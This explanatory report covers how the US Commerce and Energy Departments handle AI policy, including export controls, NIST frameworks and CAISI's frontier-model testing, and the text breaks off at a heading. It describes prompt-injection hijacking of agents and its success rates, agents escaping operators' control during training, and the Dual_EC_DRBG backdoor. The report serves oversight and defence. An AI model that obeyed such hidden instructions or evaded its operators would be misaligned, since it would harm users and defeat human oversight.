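# The Role of the Departments of Commerce and Energy in US AI Policy

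## What the two departments do and why AI falls to them

The US Departments of Commerce and Energy are civilian departments that hold much of the federal government's technical capacity to deal with artificial intelligence. Commerce promotes American industry and trade, and its agencies also set measurement standards, test AI models and license exports of advanced chips. Energy handles energy policy, funds a large share of American research in the physical sciences, and maintains the country's nuclear weapons. Successive presidents gave AI work to these departments because their staff already knew how to write technical standards, license exports and run supercomputers.

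Much of this work concerns frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. Officials learn what these models can do through evaluations, which are structured tests of a model's abilities or behavior, such as checking whether it can find and exploit a software flaw. Developers add safeguards, which include training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests and filters that block them. A model's weights are the numbers it acquires in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and can often remove its safeguards, so a stolen copy is about as useful as the original.

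### The agencies inside each department

At Commerce, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) develops measurement science and technical standards. It also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers export controls on civilian and dual-use goods, software and technology. Dual-use items have both commercial and military uses. One branch of BIS writes the rules and decides on license applications, and another investigates illegal exports.

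Two other Commerce agencies have smaller roles. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) manages the government's own use of the radio spectrum and advises on information policy. It has written reports on holding AI developers accountable and on models whose weights anyone can download. The International Trade Administration supports trade agreements and tries to anticipate supply chain disruptions. Both tasks are relevant to AI because American firms want to sell AI abroad and AI hardware depends on long international supply chains.

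None of these agencies is large. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, lists their budgets from around 2024 in its guide *US Federal Agencies*: roughly $1.5 billion for NIST, $62 million for NTIA, and $191 million for BIS, which polices American technology exports worldwide.

Energy works on a larger scale. In 2000, Congress established the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) as a semi-autonomous agency within the department. NNSA maintains the nuclear stockpile, works against the spread of nuclear weapons and responds to radiological emergencies. The Future of Life Institute puts NNSA's budget at about $25 billion. Little of that goes to AI, but NNSA's scientists know how nuclear weapons work, and nobody can judge whether a model's answer about a warhead is actually dangerous without such knowledge.

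The Energy Department's Office of Science is the largest federal sponsor of basic research in the physical sciences, and its program for advanced scientific computing receives more than $1.1 billion. The Office of Cybersecurity, Energy Security, and Emergency Response protects energy infrastructure against cyberattacks, physical attacks and supply failures. In 2019 the department opened an office to coordinate its AI work, and in 2023 it replaced that office with an Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies, which had a budget of $5 million.

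Energy also has 17 national laboratories, which do much of the department's technical work. Nearly all of them are federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs), which the government funds and an outside organization runs. For example, Iowa State University runs Ames National Laboratory, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Master Government List of Federally Funded R&D Centers*. Federal procurement rules, as reproduced by FindLaw, allow this arrangement only for a special long-term need that an agency's own staff and ordinary contractors cannot meet as effectively.

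Researchers at an FFRDC are not civil servants, so civil service hiring rules do not bind their employer. This is a considerable advantage in AI. The Federation of American Scientists reports in *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* that new PhDs who join AI companies often receive twice the pay cap that covers the overwhelming majority of government workers, and that senior researchers earn five times the cap or more. The arrangement also has problems, and the Federation notes that Energy tightened oversight of its laboratories after concerns about how it managed them, then drew complaints of micromanagement.

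Commerce relies far less than Energy on federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs). These centers spent $31.3 billion of federal research money in fiscal year 2025, of which $18.2 billion came from Energy and $102 million from Commerce, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Federally financed R&D expenditures at federally funded research and development centers*. Commerce sponsors only one, a cybersecurity center operated by the nonprofit MITRE Corporation. That center spent $29.6 million on R&D, compared with $2.29 billion at Energy's Oak Ridge National Laboratory, according to a companion table, *R&D expenditures at federally funded research and development centers*. Commerce, which has the larger role in testing frontier models, therefore has to do most of that work with civil servants or borrow people from elsewhere.

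### Rules, advice and resources

An agency's power over AI depends on whether it can issue binding rules, and BIS can. For example, a company needs a license to sell a controlled AI chip to a buyer in China, and shipping the chip without one is illegal. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 provides the legal basis for these rules, and BIS has its own enforcement staff.

NIST works mostly by persuasion. Its AI Risk Management Framework is a guide for organizations that build or use AI systems. Congress required NIST to write the framework in collaboration with Energy and others, and the statute calls it "voluntary" (U.S. Code, 2021). Federal News Network described the result as non-binding and not specific to any industry.

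Voluntary guidance can become mandatory, though, when another agency adopts it. In 2023 President Biden directed the Department of Homeland Security to incorporate the framework into its safety guidelines for critical infrastructure such as power and water systems, and told his advisers to look for ways to require suitable parts of those guidelines. NIST would have remained an adviser, while each industry's regulators would have imposed the requirements.

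Energy's influence comes largely from the computers, land and classified information it controls. Congress has directed the Secretary of Energy to make high-performance computers at the national laboratories available for AI research. The department can shape that research by deciding who gets time on its machines, without regulating anyone. Its land gives it similar influence because data centers need sites. Developers also cannot check a model against classified nuclear weapons information unless Energy takes part.

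### What Congress has given them

No statute gives either department general authority over AI. Congress has passed laws on parts of the subject, and presidents have filled in much of the rest by executive order. A statute can bind companies as well as agencies, and it stays in force until Congress repeals it, it expires or a court strikes it down. An executive order is a president's written instruction to the executive branch. A president can use one to direct how a department uses the powers and money Congress has already granted, but not to create new ones, and any later president can revoke it.

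The closest thing to a founding statute is the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on January 1, 2021. Its provisions, in the U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2020), cover research and coordination. They set up an interagency committee that the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy co-chairs permanently, with the other chair rotating each year among Commerce, Energy and the National Science Foundation. The Secretary of Commerce appoints an outside committee to advise on many topics, including progress toward artificial general intelligence.

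Congress also gave Energy its own research program under the Act. Its topics range from better scientific simulations to "safety and robustness, including assurance, verification, validation, security, and control". Congress authorized $200 million for the program in fiscal year 2021, rising to about $262 million in 2025. An authorization only permits spending, and Congress must still appropriate the money in a separate law.

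The Act gave NIST an additional mission, set out in the U.S. Code under *Standards for artificial intelligence*, to advance frameworks, standards and guidelines for AI and to support a framework for reducing its risks. Congress extended this work in 2022 through provisions codified under *National Institute of Standards and Technology for the Future*, which cover measurement research for AI chips and technical standards for safe and trustworthy systems.

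These powers are useful for studying AI, but they do not let NIST or Energy order a company to test a model, hand over its results or delay a release. The Initiative also ends at the start of 2031, ten years after the Act became law.

### Executive Order 14110

President Biden went much further with Executive Order 14110, signed on October 30, 2023. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), covers competition, workers, civil rights, consumer protection, privacy and the government's own use of AI. Its safety provisions assigned much of the work to Commerce and Energy.

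NIST had 270 days, until late July 2024, to write guidelines for developing AI safely. These included a generative AI companion to the Risk Management Framework. Generative AI produces text, images or other content. NIST also had to write guidelines for red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws.

Energy had the same 270 days to plan its own evaluation tools and begin building them as far as its appropriations allowed. At a minimum, the tools had to show whether a model could produce outputs that posed nuclear, biological or chemical threats, or threats to critical infrastructure and energy security. Biden restricted the work to guarding against those threats and also wanted Energy to develop guardrails to reduce them.

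The part of the order that legally bound companies concerned what it called dual-use foundation models. These are broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gave three examples: helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards, which was sensible because safeguards can easily fail or be removed.

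Within 90 days Commerce had to require developers of such models to report their training plans, the ownership and protection of the model weights, and the results of their red-team tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report as well. Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, the reporting duties applied at these thresholds:

| What triggered a report | Interim threshold |
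|---|---|
| Training a model | more than 10^26 operations |
| Training a model mainly on biological sequence data | more than 10^23 operations |
| Holding a computing cluster in one data center | capacity of 10^20 operations per second, with fast internal networking |

An operation here is a single arithmetic step. A cluster exactly at the threshold would need a little under twelve days to perform 10^26 of them at its full theoretical speed, and real clusters run well below that speed. The training threshold for biological data was a thousand times lower, so a much smaller training run could trigger a report.

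Biden had to base these duties on existing statutes. He used the Defense Production Act to require the reports, and the Department of Commerce announced the same day that BIS would invoke it. The Act is a Cold War law on securing industrial supplies for national defense. He used a second law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, for a separate set of rules on cloud computing companies. Commerce was to propose these rules, which would require a company to tell the department when a foreign customer rented its machines to train a large model that could be used in cyberattacks. Neither statute mentions frontier models, and it was always debatable whether a law about defense supplies could support a continuing duty to report on software.

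### Revocation and the AI Action Plan

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office. The revocation was item (ggg) in an order that undid many of his predecessor's actions, according to a note in the U.S. Code. A second order, published in the Federal Register (2025) on January 31, instructed White House advisers to review everything agencies had done under Executive Order 14110 and to write an action plan for AI.

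NIST kept its AI mission and Energy kept its research program after the revocation because Congress had established both by statute. CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, was more vulnerable because, according to the Future of Life Institute, NIST's authority to create it came from the requirements of Executive Order 14110. The unit survived because the new administration chose to keep it, and it took its present name in June 2025.

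The administration published the plan on July 23, 2025, under the title *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*. AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, lists it as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). The plan is a list of recommended policy actions, most of which name the agencies that should carry them out, and is not a statute or an executive order. In it, the administration dismissed Biden's order as the forerunner of "an onerous regulatory regime".

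Even so, much of the safety work went back to the same offices. CAISI would lead the evaluation of frontier models for national security risks, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. It would also examine Chinese models for censorship and hidden vulnerabilities. Commerce would explore ways to verify where advanced chips are, draft new export controls on components of chipmaking equipment, and organize the export of complete American AI systems to allies. The administration also wanted NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change and diversity, equity and inclusion from the Risk Management Framework.

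Energy has fewer leading roles in the plan. It shares the science of measuring AI with NIST and the National Science Foundation (NSF). It would work with NSF to build testbeds and secure computing environments for restricted federal data, and with CAISI and the intelligence agencies to collect information on foreign frontier AI projects.

The Federation of American Scientists counts nearly two fifths of the plan's recommendations as involving Commerce, which supports its case for a new AI laboratory at the department. The count is broad, since many recommendations name several agencies at once. Even a stricter count would leave Commerce with a lot of work, and the plan could not appropriate money for any of it. The Federation expects the department to struggle for lack of staff, given what AI companies pay.

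The largest change from 2023 was in what the government asked of developers. Biden had ordered Commerce to require companies to report their test results. Under the Action Plan, CAISI evaluates models "in partnership with frontier AI developers", so the government can examine an unreleased model only if the company is willing to share it.

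## Measurement and voluntary standards at NIST

NIST's main statutory powers, as listed by the Future of Life Institute, include publishing reference data, signing research agreements with companies and asking manufacturers to take part in voluntary product standards. It cannot fine a company or keep a product off the market, but companies often follow its publications. Federal agencies must buy products that meet some NIST standards, and manufacturers would usually rather build to one respected standard than argue with every customer about what is good enough. This influence depends on trust in NIST's technical judgment, which its work in cryptography has both built and damaged.

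### The competition for a new encryption standard

In 1977 NIST's predecessor adopted the Data Encryption Standard, a method of scrambling data that IBM had designed with advice from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own. Its 56-bit keys had about 72 quadrillion possible values, which by the 1990s was too few to stop an attacker from trying them all. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a key in under three days.

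Some cryptographers had also suspected for years that NSA had weakened the 1977 design, because IBM and NSA kept their reasoning secret. NIST therefore chose the replacement in public. It announced the plan in January 1997, took comments on the requirements and issued a formal call for entries that September. Each team had to submit a cipher that worked with keys of 128, 192 and 256 bits, explain the design and agree to let anyone in the world use it royalty-free if it won.

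NIST received 21 submissions and accepted 15 as complete. It then invited outsiders to break them, which rival teams had a strong incentive to do. Cryptographers found a weakness in Deutsche Telekom's entry at the same conference where its designers presented it. In August 1999 NIST cut the field to five, using the published attacks and speed tests on devices from smart cards to servers, and opened another round of attacks and comments. In October 2000 it chose Rijndael, by the Belgian cryptographers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen. Nobody had found a practical attack on any of the finalists, but Rijndael ran well on almost any hardware. NIST published a long report explaining the choice.

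Rijndael became the Advanced Encryption Standard in 2001, and from May 2002 federal agencies had to use it or another approved method when they encrypted sensitive unclassified information. Private companies had no legal duty to use it, but Wi-Fi equipment makers adopted it within a few years, Intel built instructions for it into its processors, and it now protects much of the world's web traffic. A NIST-commissioned study estimated the economic benefit at about $250 billion over two decades. That is probably too high, since industry would have settled on another good cipher without NIST's competition.

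### The random number generator that NIST withdrew

Encryption also needs random numbers, because an attacker who can predict a key does not have to break the cipher. In 2006 NIST published a standard containing four random number generators. One of them, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from NSA. NIST included it without a competition, although cryptographers had complained that it was slow and its output was slightly biased.

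The generator uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. An elliptic curve is a set of points with a rule for adding them, so multiplying a point by a whole number means adding it to itself that many times. This is easy to do and, for large numbers, practically impossible to undo. The generator holds a secret number s and repeats two steps:

1. It computes sQ and outputs most of that point's first coordinate, leaving off 16 bits.
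2. It computes sP and uses that point's first coordinate as the next secret number.

Suppose whoever chose the points knows a number d for which P = dQ. That person can take one output, try all 65,536 possibilities for the missing bits and recover sQ, using a little more output to check which guess was right. Multiplying by d gives d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP, which contains the next secret number. The person can use that number to predict all of the generator's later output.

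Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed this out in 2007. They did not claim that anybody had d, and outsiders could not check, because NSA had not shown how it chose the points. NIST left the generator in the standard for six more years. In September 2013, citing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, the New York Times reported that NSA had planted the weakness. Within days NIST advised against using the generator, and in 2014 it removed the generator from the draft revision. Nobody has published d, so the backdoor is still strongly suspected but not proven.

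A committee of outside experts reviewed the affair in 2014. It told NIST to hire more cryptographers and to be ready to reject NSA's advice, which the law still requires NIST to seek. In 2016 NIST published rules for developing cryptographic standards that commit it to seek public comment and be open about NSA's part in the work. It also returned to holding competitions, and that year it called for ciphers that could withstand a future quantum computer. In 2022 two researchers broke one candidate, SIKE, in about an hour on an ordinary processor. SIKE had survived three rounds of review, but NIST had not yet standardized it.

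### Precedents in cybersecurity and face recognition

A company's security depends on hundreds of choices about staff, software and suppliers, which no competition can settle. In 2013 President Obama ordered NIST to write a Cybersecurity Framework for critical infrastructure, and NIST published it in 2014. The framework is a structured list of outcomes, such as keeping an inventory of hardware, and each organization decides how to achieve them. *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (NIST, 2026) lists the current version's six functions as Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. An organization writes one profile of the outcomes it achieves now and another of those it wants to achieve, then works to close the gap. In August 2026 NIST released a draft guide to using AI for this kind of analysis (Vance, *NIST Releases Draft AI Guide for CSF Analysis*, 2026).

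NIST's face recognition tests, by contrast, produce numbers. Developers send their software to NIST, which runs it on its own computers, using photographs the developers have never seen, and publishes the error rates under each developer's name. In 2018 the most accurate program failed in 0.2% of searches, compared with 4% in 2014. In 2019 NIST tested 189 programs for differences between demographic groups. Many falsely matched Asian and Black faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces, while others showed little difference. A police department or an airline could therefore look up a product before buying it, and developers with bad results had a reason to improve their software.

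### The AI Risk Management Framework

The AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST published in January 2023, is much more like the Cybersecurity Framework than the face recognition tests. NIST wrote it over about 18 months of workshops and public drafts. It sorts the work of handling AI risk into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) and divides these into 72 specific outcomes.

A model that predicts sepsis shows what the functions involve. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better when doctors treat it early. Epic, a company that sells medical records software, supplied hundreds of American hospitals with a model that scores each patient's risk. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published a test of the model on about 38,000 hospital stays. The framework did not exist yet, but a hospital could apply it to such a model as follows.

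Governing means deciding who is responsible. The hospital names an executive accountable for the model, decides who may switch it off, and negotiates a contract that requires the vendor to share test results and announce updates. This work continues throughout the other three functions.

Mapping means writing down what the model is for and what could go wrong. Here the purpose is to prompt a nurse to examine a patient, and a score alone should not trigger treatment. The model might miss a patient, lead to needless antibiotics, or raise so many alarms that nurses start to ignore them. The hospital can also decide at this stage not to use the model.

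The hospital measures the model's performance by running it on its own patients before anyone acts on the alerts, because a vendor's figures may not hold elsewhere. A standard score for such models is the probability that the model ranks a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Epic had reported scores between 0.76 and 0.83, but the Michigan researchers found 0.63. The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis even though it raised alerts in 18% of all hospital stays. Only 12% of the alerts were correct, so nurses would have had to examine about eight patients to find one case.

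Managing means acting on those results. The hospital might change the alert threshold, restrict the model to wards where it does well, or turn it off. If it still uses the model, it has to keep checking its performance, because the patients and the software change over time.

Critics object that a framework like this is too general to test compliance against. It does not specify how many missed cases are too many. A hospital that discussed the 67% figure and kept the model unchanged could claim to follow the framework about as easily as one that switched the model off. An auditor can confirm that a policy exists but has no standard for judging it inadequate.

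NIST's defenders reply that no single threshold could suit a sepsis alarm, a résumé filter and a chatbot, and that NIST deliberately leaves the tolerable level of risk to each organization and its regulators. NIST fills in some detail through profiles for particular uses. Its 2024 profile for generative AI covers 12 risks and suggests more than 200 actions. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page the agency has since retitled, links to a concept note for a critical infrastructure profile. The defenders are right about thresholds, but they largely concede the objection, because testing compliance requires a more specific document than the framework.

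There is also little evidence on how many organizations use the framework or whether it makes their systems safer, since nobody has to report on a voluntary guide. The older Cybersecurity Framework has the same problem. In 2020, six years after that framework's release, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, found that most of the agencies overseeing critical infrastructure had no way to determine how far companies had adopted it.

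### Agents and evaluation methods

NIST's work in 2025 and 2026 deals more with measurement, and much of it concerns AI agents, which are systems that use a model to take actions, such as browsing the web or running code, with little supervision. One danger is hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads. In January 2025 CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, published tests of an agent in simulated workplaces. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. Allowing 25 attempts at each task raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. A low hijacking rate may therefore reflect only weak attacks or too few attempts.

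In February 2026, CAISI launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative. *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), from ANSI, the private institute that coordinates American standards work, lists its three parts: industry-led standards and American leadership in international standards bodies; open-source protocols; and research on the security and identity of agents. Identity matters because an agent that pays an invoice has to prove whom it is acting for and what that person has allowed. According to its page on the *AI Agent Standards Initiative*, NIST is hosting technical meetings and looking for gaps in existing standards, rather than dictating the answers.

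CAISI has also worked on the statistics of evaluation. According to NIST's summary, AI 800-3 argues that evaluators should state the statistical model they use to interpret their results. For example, if an AI model answers 80% of 200 questions correctly, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200), or about 2.8 percentage points, so its true rate on similar questions could plausibly be anywhere from 74% to 86%. A rival that scores 84% may have done better only because of which questions were chosen. But if the evaluator cares only about those 200 questions, the choice of questions adds no uncertainty. Two evaluators can therefore correctly report different margins of error for the same result. Another report, AI 800-4, covers the difficulties of monitoring systems after their release.

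In July 2026, NIST extended the method of its face recognition tests to other AI models. According to *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026), the agency's new AI Technology Evaluation grades models in selected areas on data that NIST keeps from developers. Keeping the data secret helps because a model may have seen a public test during training, and a high score may then reflect memory rather than ability.

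Some of the latest guidance covers agents that escape their operators' control. In October 2026 NIST, NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued ten voluntary practices for developers whose agents break the rules during training or evaluation, according to Executive Gov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The agencies advise developers to watch for unexpected activity, shut it down, confirm that they have contained the agent before letting it resume work, and notify the government. CAISI wrote the practices under a new official name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, because a recent executive order directs agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

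NIST also plans to revise its general guide to responding to computer security incidents. The revised guide could have one part on cyberattacks involving AI systems and another on misuse, malfunction and unintended actions, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. The split is sensible because an AI agent can do harm even if no one has broken into a system. Participants at a NIST workshop in May warned that agents may fail faster than human responders can react.

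### How voluntary guidance gains force

Contracts are the most direct way for NIST guidance to become binding. Since the end of 2017, the Defense Department has required contractors that hold certain sensitive information to meet the 110 security requirements in a NIST publication. A contractor that falsely claims to meet them can be sued for fraud. In 2024, Pennsylvania State University, without admitting liability, paid $1.25 million to settle allegations that it had not met such requirements.

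The government could do the same with AI, and it has taken first steps. CAISI has agreements with developers to test frontier models. According to NIST, it has also arranged with the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, to support evaluation when agencies buy AI through a shared platform called USAi. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies which contract terms to require when they buy language models, according to JD Supra's *Trump Executive Order targets “Excessive” state AI laws*. Those terms serve the administration's "Unbiased AI Principles" rather than NIST's framework, but they show that a purchasing rule can influence a developer that no regulator supervises.

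State legislatures have written NIST's work into legal defenses. Under the Texas Responsible AI Governance Act, in force since January 2026, a company can avoid liability if it finds its own violation through internal review and substantially complies with NIST's generative AI profile or a comparable framework. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 would have offered a similar defense to companies that corrected their violations. Colorado postponed the act and, before it took effect, replaced it in May 2026 with what National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026) describes as a narrower law on consequential automated decisions. Such defenses make the framework's vagueness a practical problem, because a court may have to decide what substantial compliance with it means.

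### Commerce's review of state AI laws

While states were giving NIST's guidance legal weight, President Trump asked Commerce to help him challenge state AI laws. The White House's *Executive Order 14365* (2025), signed on December 11, gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to publish an evaluation identifying "onerous" state laws that conflict with federal AI policy, as well as laws to refer to a new Justice Department task force. LawAI, a legal research institute, explains that the task force would then sue on the grounds that a state law burdens interstate commerce or conflicts with existing federal rules.

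The order also used broadband funding to put pressure on states. Commerce's telecommunications agency, NTIA, runs a $42.45 billion program to extend broadband to places that lack it, and about $21 billion will remain after states pay for construction. States with onerous AI laws were to lose access to that remainder as far as federal law allows. The remainder is large for some states, such as New Hampshire, which received $18.6 million for construction and has nearly $200 million left over, according to *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (Keith, 2026).

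Commerce missed the March 11, 2026 deadline for both the evaluation and the funding rules, according to Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026). The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a group that litigates for free enterprise, noted in June that the evaluation was still missing. Keith reported that at the end of September six senators from both parties were still asking for the funding guidance. In late November, Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reviewed the year's federal moves against state AI laws without mentioning a list from Commerce.

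The threat had effects even without a list. Missouri legislators hesitated over a bill that would have made a person or company liable for any harm an AI model causes, because they feared losing $900 million, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Missouri Lawmakers Fear AI Bill Could Jeopardize Non-Deployment Funds* (2026). Louisiana legislators dropped or stopped work on four bills after the governor's office told them the White House objected, though they may have been responding to the White House more than to the risk of losing funds. NTIA's chief of staff said the agency had only a "handful" of laws in mind, but the agency did not name them, so legislators could not tell whether their own bills would put funding at risk. At an April hearing, Senator Brian Schatz asked whether the standard was simply not to legislate on AI. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick answered that everyone should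 work together on best practices, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Lutnick Aiming for Non-Deployment Guidance ‘Over the Next Two Months’* (2026).

Many states went ahead regardless. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly regulating AI, and the National Law Review reported that legislative activity accelerated from May through August. Colorado retreated, but it was also facing lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI, so the broadband money alone cannot explain its decision.

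The funding condition would be open to challenge if Commerce applied it. The Supreme Court has held that Congress must state the conditions on federal grants clearly and that they must relate to the purpose of the program. The broadband law of 2021 does not mention AI regulation, and in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a provision that would have tied broadband money to a pause in state AI laws. Commerce could point out that the 2021 law lets NTIA approve other uses of leftover money, but those uses must serve the program's goals, and it is hard to see how an AI liability law in Missouri slows rural broadband. California responded to separate federal conditions in another way in November 2026, accepting its broadband money while disputing the conditions and insisting on its net neutrality rules (Neenan 2026, *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions*).

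## Testing frontier models at Commerce

Developers send NIST their face recognition software because a good published score helps them sell it. Frontier models are harder to test this way because the developer may not have released the model yet, its weights are a valuable secret, and some of the most important questions concern weapons. CAISI needs developers' consent to examine these models and has published only a small part of its results.

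### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at an international AI safety summit in Britain, and placed it inside NIST. EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, a wiki page, gives the institute's first budget as $10 million and names Elizabeth Kelly as its first director, from February 2024. By the end of 2024, more than 280 organizations had joined a consortium to work with the institute.

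Executive Order 14110 did not give the institute the right to test models itself, so it relied on voluntary agreements with developers. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic each signed an agreement to let it examine major new models before and after release. The companies also benefited, because government experts can look for dangers that a developer's own staff are not cleared to know about.

The institute carried out its first two pre-deployment tests with its British counterpart. They covered OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and NIST published reports on both in late 2024. In one part of the o1 test, the model solved 45% of 40 public cybersecurity challenges, compared with 35% for the best earlier model.

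Kelly left in February 2025, soon after President Trump returned to office. In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute, dropping the word "safety", and gave it new duties. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the unit's current web page, it concentrates on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It also compares American models with those of adversaries, looks for backdoors in foreign systems, and represents the United States in opposing foreign regulation that the administration considers burdensome. This last duty is in tension with testing because it makes CAISI an advocate for the companies whose models it examines.

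On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit Lutnick's instructions and the AI Action Plan, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. In August, Representative Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked Lutnick why CAISI had reportedly removed documentation about its testing agreements. Without the text of the agreements, outsiders cannot easily check what a developer has promised, such as how long before release it will give CAISI a model.

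### How an evaluation works

An evaluation of an unreleased American model starts when the developer gives CAISI access. NIST says that developers frequently provide versions with reduced or removed safeguards. A model that refuses to attack a computer scores the same as one that can't, so evaluators who tested only the public version could underestimate the model's capabilities.

CAISI can test an open-weight model without anyone's permission, because anyone can download the weights. In the summer of 2026 it tested GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the evaluators ran the model on their own cloud servers with the settings Z.ai recommends. They first reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that they had set the model up correctly.

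When CAISI compared American models' abilities with GLM-5.2's, it used versions of the American models with the developers' filters off but the trained refusals still in place, so it may have slightly underestimated what those models can do. It tested the safeguards separately, on the public versions.

The evaluators also have to choose tasks, and cyber tasks are the easiest to score because an attack on a test machine either works or fails. ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 real flaws in the engine that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model has to write the most powerful exploit it can, meaning code that takes advantage of the flaw. Sixteen markers record how far it gets, from crashing the engine to running arbitrary code. CAISI also uses puzzles in which the model breaks into a practice system to find hidden text,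 and cyber ranges, which are simulated networks.

Biology is harder to test because checking an answer could mean making a pathogen. CAISI has a private set of sensitive questions and measures whether a model answers them and in how much detail. It does not measure whether the answers are right, so a model that confidently gives wrong answers will look more dangerous than it is.

For chemistry, CAISI worked with Scale AI, a company that builds tests and training data for AI. Their benchmark, DualChem, has 600 dual-use questions, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which were generally right about half the time. The best reached roughly 67%. The models usually answered even questions they had recognized as dual-use, and they did not become more cautious when the risk was high and the benefit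 low. Scale withholds the test data from developers. The partnership gives CAISI expertise it would struggle to hire, but Scale has a stake in the results because Meta, which develops frontier models, bought 49% of the company in 2025.

Uplift is evaluators' term for how much further a person gets with a model's help than without it. Question sets cannot fully capture uplift, and the direct way to measure it is to give the same task to people with and without the model. According to *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026), CAISI's draft guidance on automated benchmarks, which NIST released in January 2026, acknowledges that benchmarks are less effective where people take part. In November CAISI followed it with a draft on uplift, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (NIST, 2026), and asked for comments by February 22.

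Some of a model's answers are too sensitive to check on an unclassified computer. The May 2026 agreements allow testing in classified settings, and experts from other agencies can join through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group that CAISI convenes. CAISI's mandate is to lead unclassified evaluations, so it depends on those agencies for the most secret subjects.

Many tasks take a long series of steps, so CAISI puts the model in a simple agent program that lets it run commands and read the results. CAISI also limits how much work the model can do. On several of the GLM-5.2 tests, the limit was 500,000 or 1 million weighted tokens. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. Each token the model writes counts as 1, each new token it reads counts as 0.23, and every token it reads, whether new or reread, adds 0.02. An agent that writes 500,000 tokens and reads 10 million,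 of which 1 million are new, uses 500,000 + 230,000 + 200,000 = 930,000 weighted tokens, just under the higher limit. A model that fails within the limit might succeed with a larger one, which a well-funded attacker could pay for.

Each test produces a percentage, but averaging the percentages would be misleading, because some tests are harder than others and not every model takes every test. CAISI uses item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model succeeds with probability

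p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. For the overall comparison with GLM-5.2, it used 15 benchmarks and 35 models. It scales the abilities so that an extra 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. If one model has an even chance at a task, a model 400 points above it succeeds about 91% of the time.

CAISI can estimate how many months one model is behind another by plotting the scores against release dates. In spring 2026 it put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. The estimate depends on which tests are included. A model that is excellent at mathematics and poor at hacking can get the same overall score as a model with the opposite strengths, so CAISI calculates a separate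 score for cyber ability.

Finally, the evaluators tell the developer what they found. In 2025 CAISI told OpenAI about flaws that could have let an attacker take over a user's session in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a web browser. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, though developers are not obliged to do so.

### The DeepSeek evaluation of September 2025

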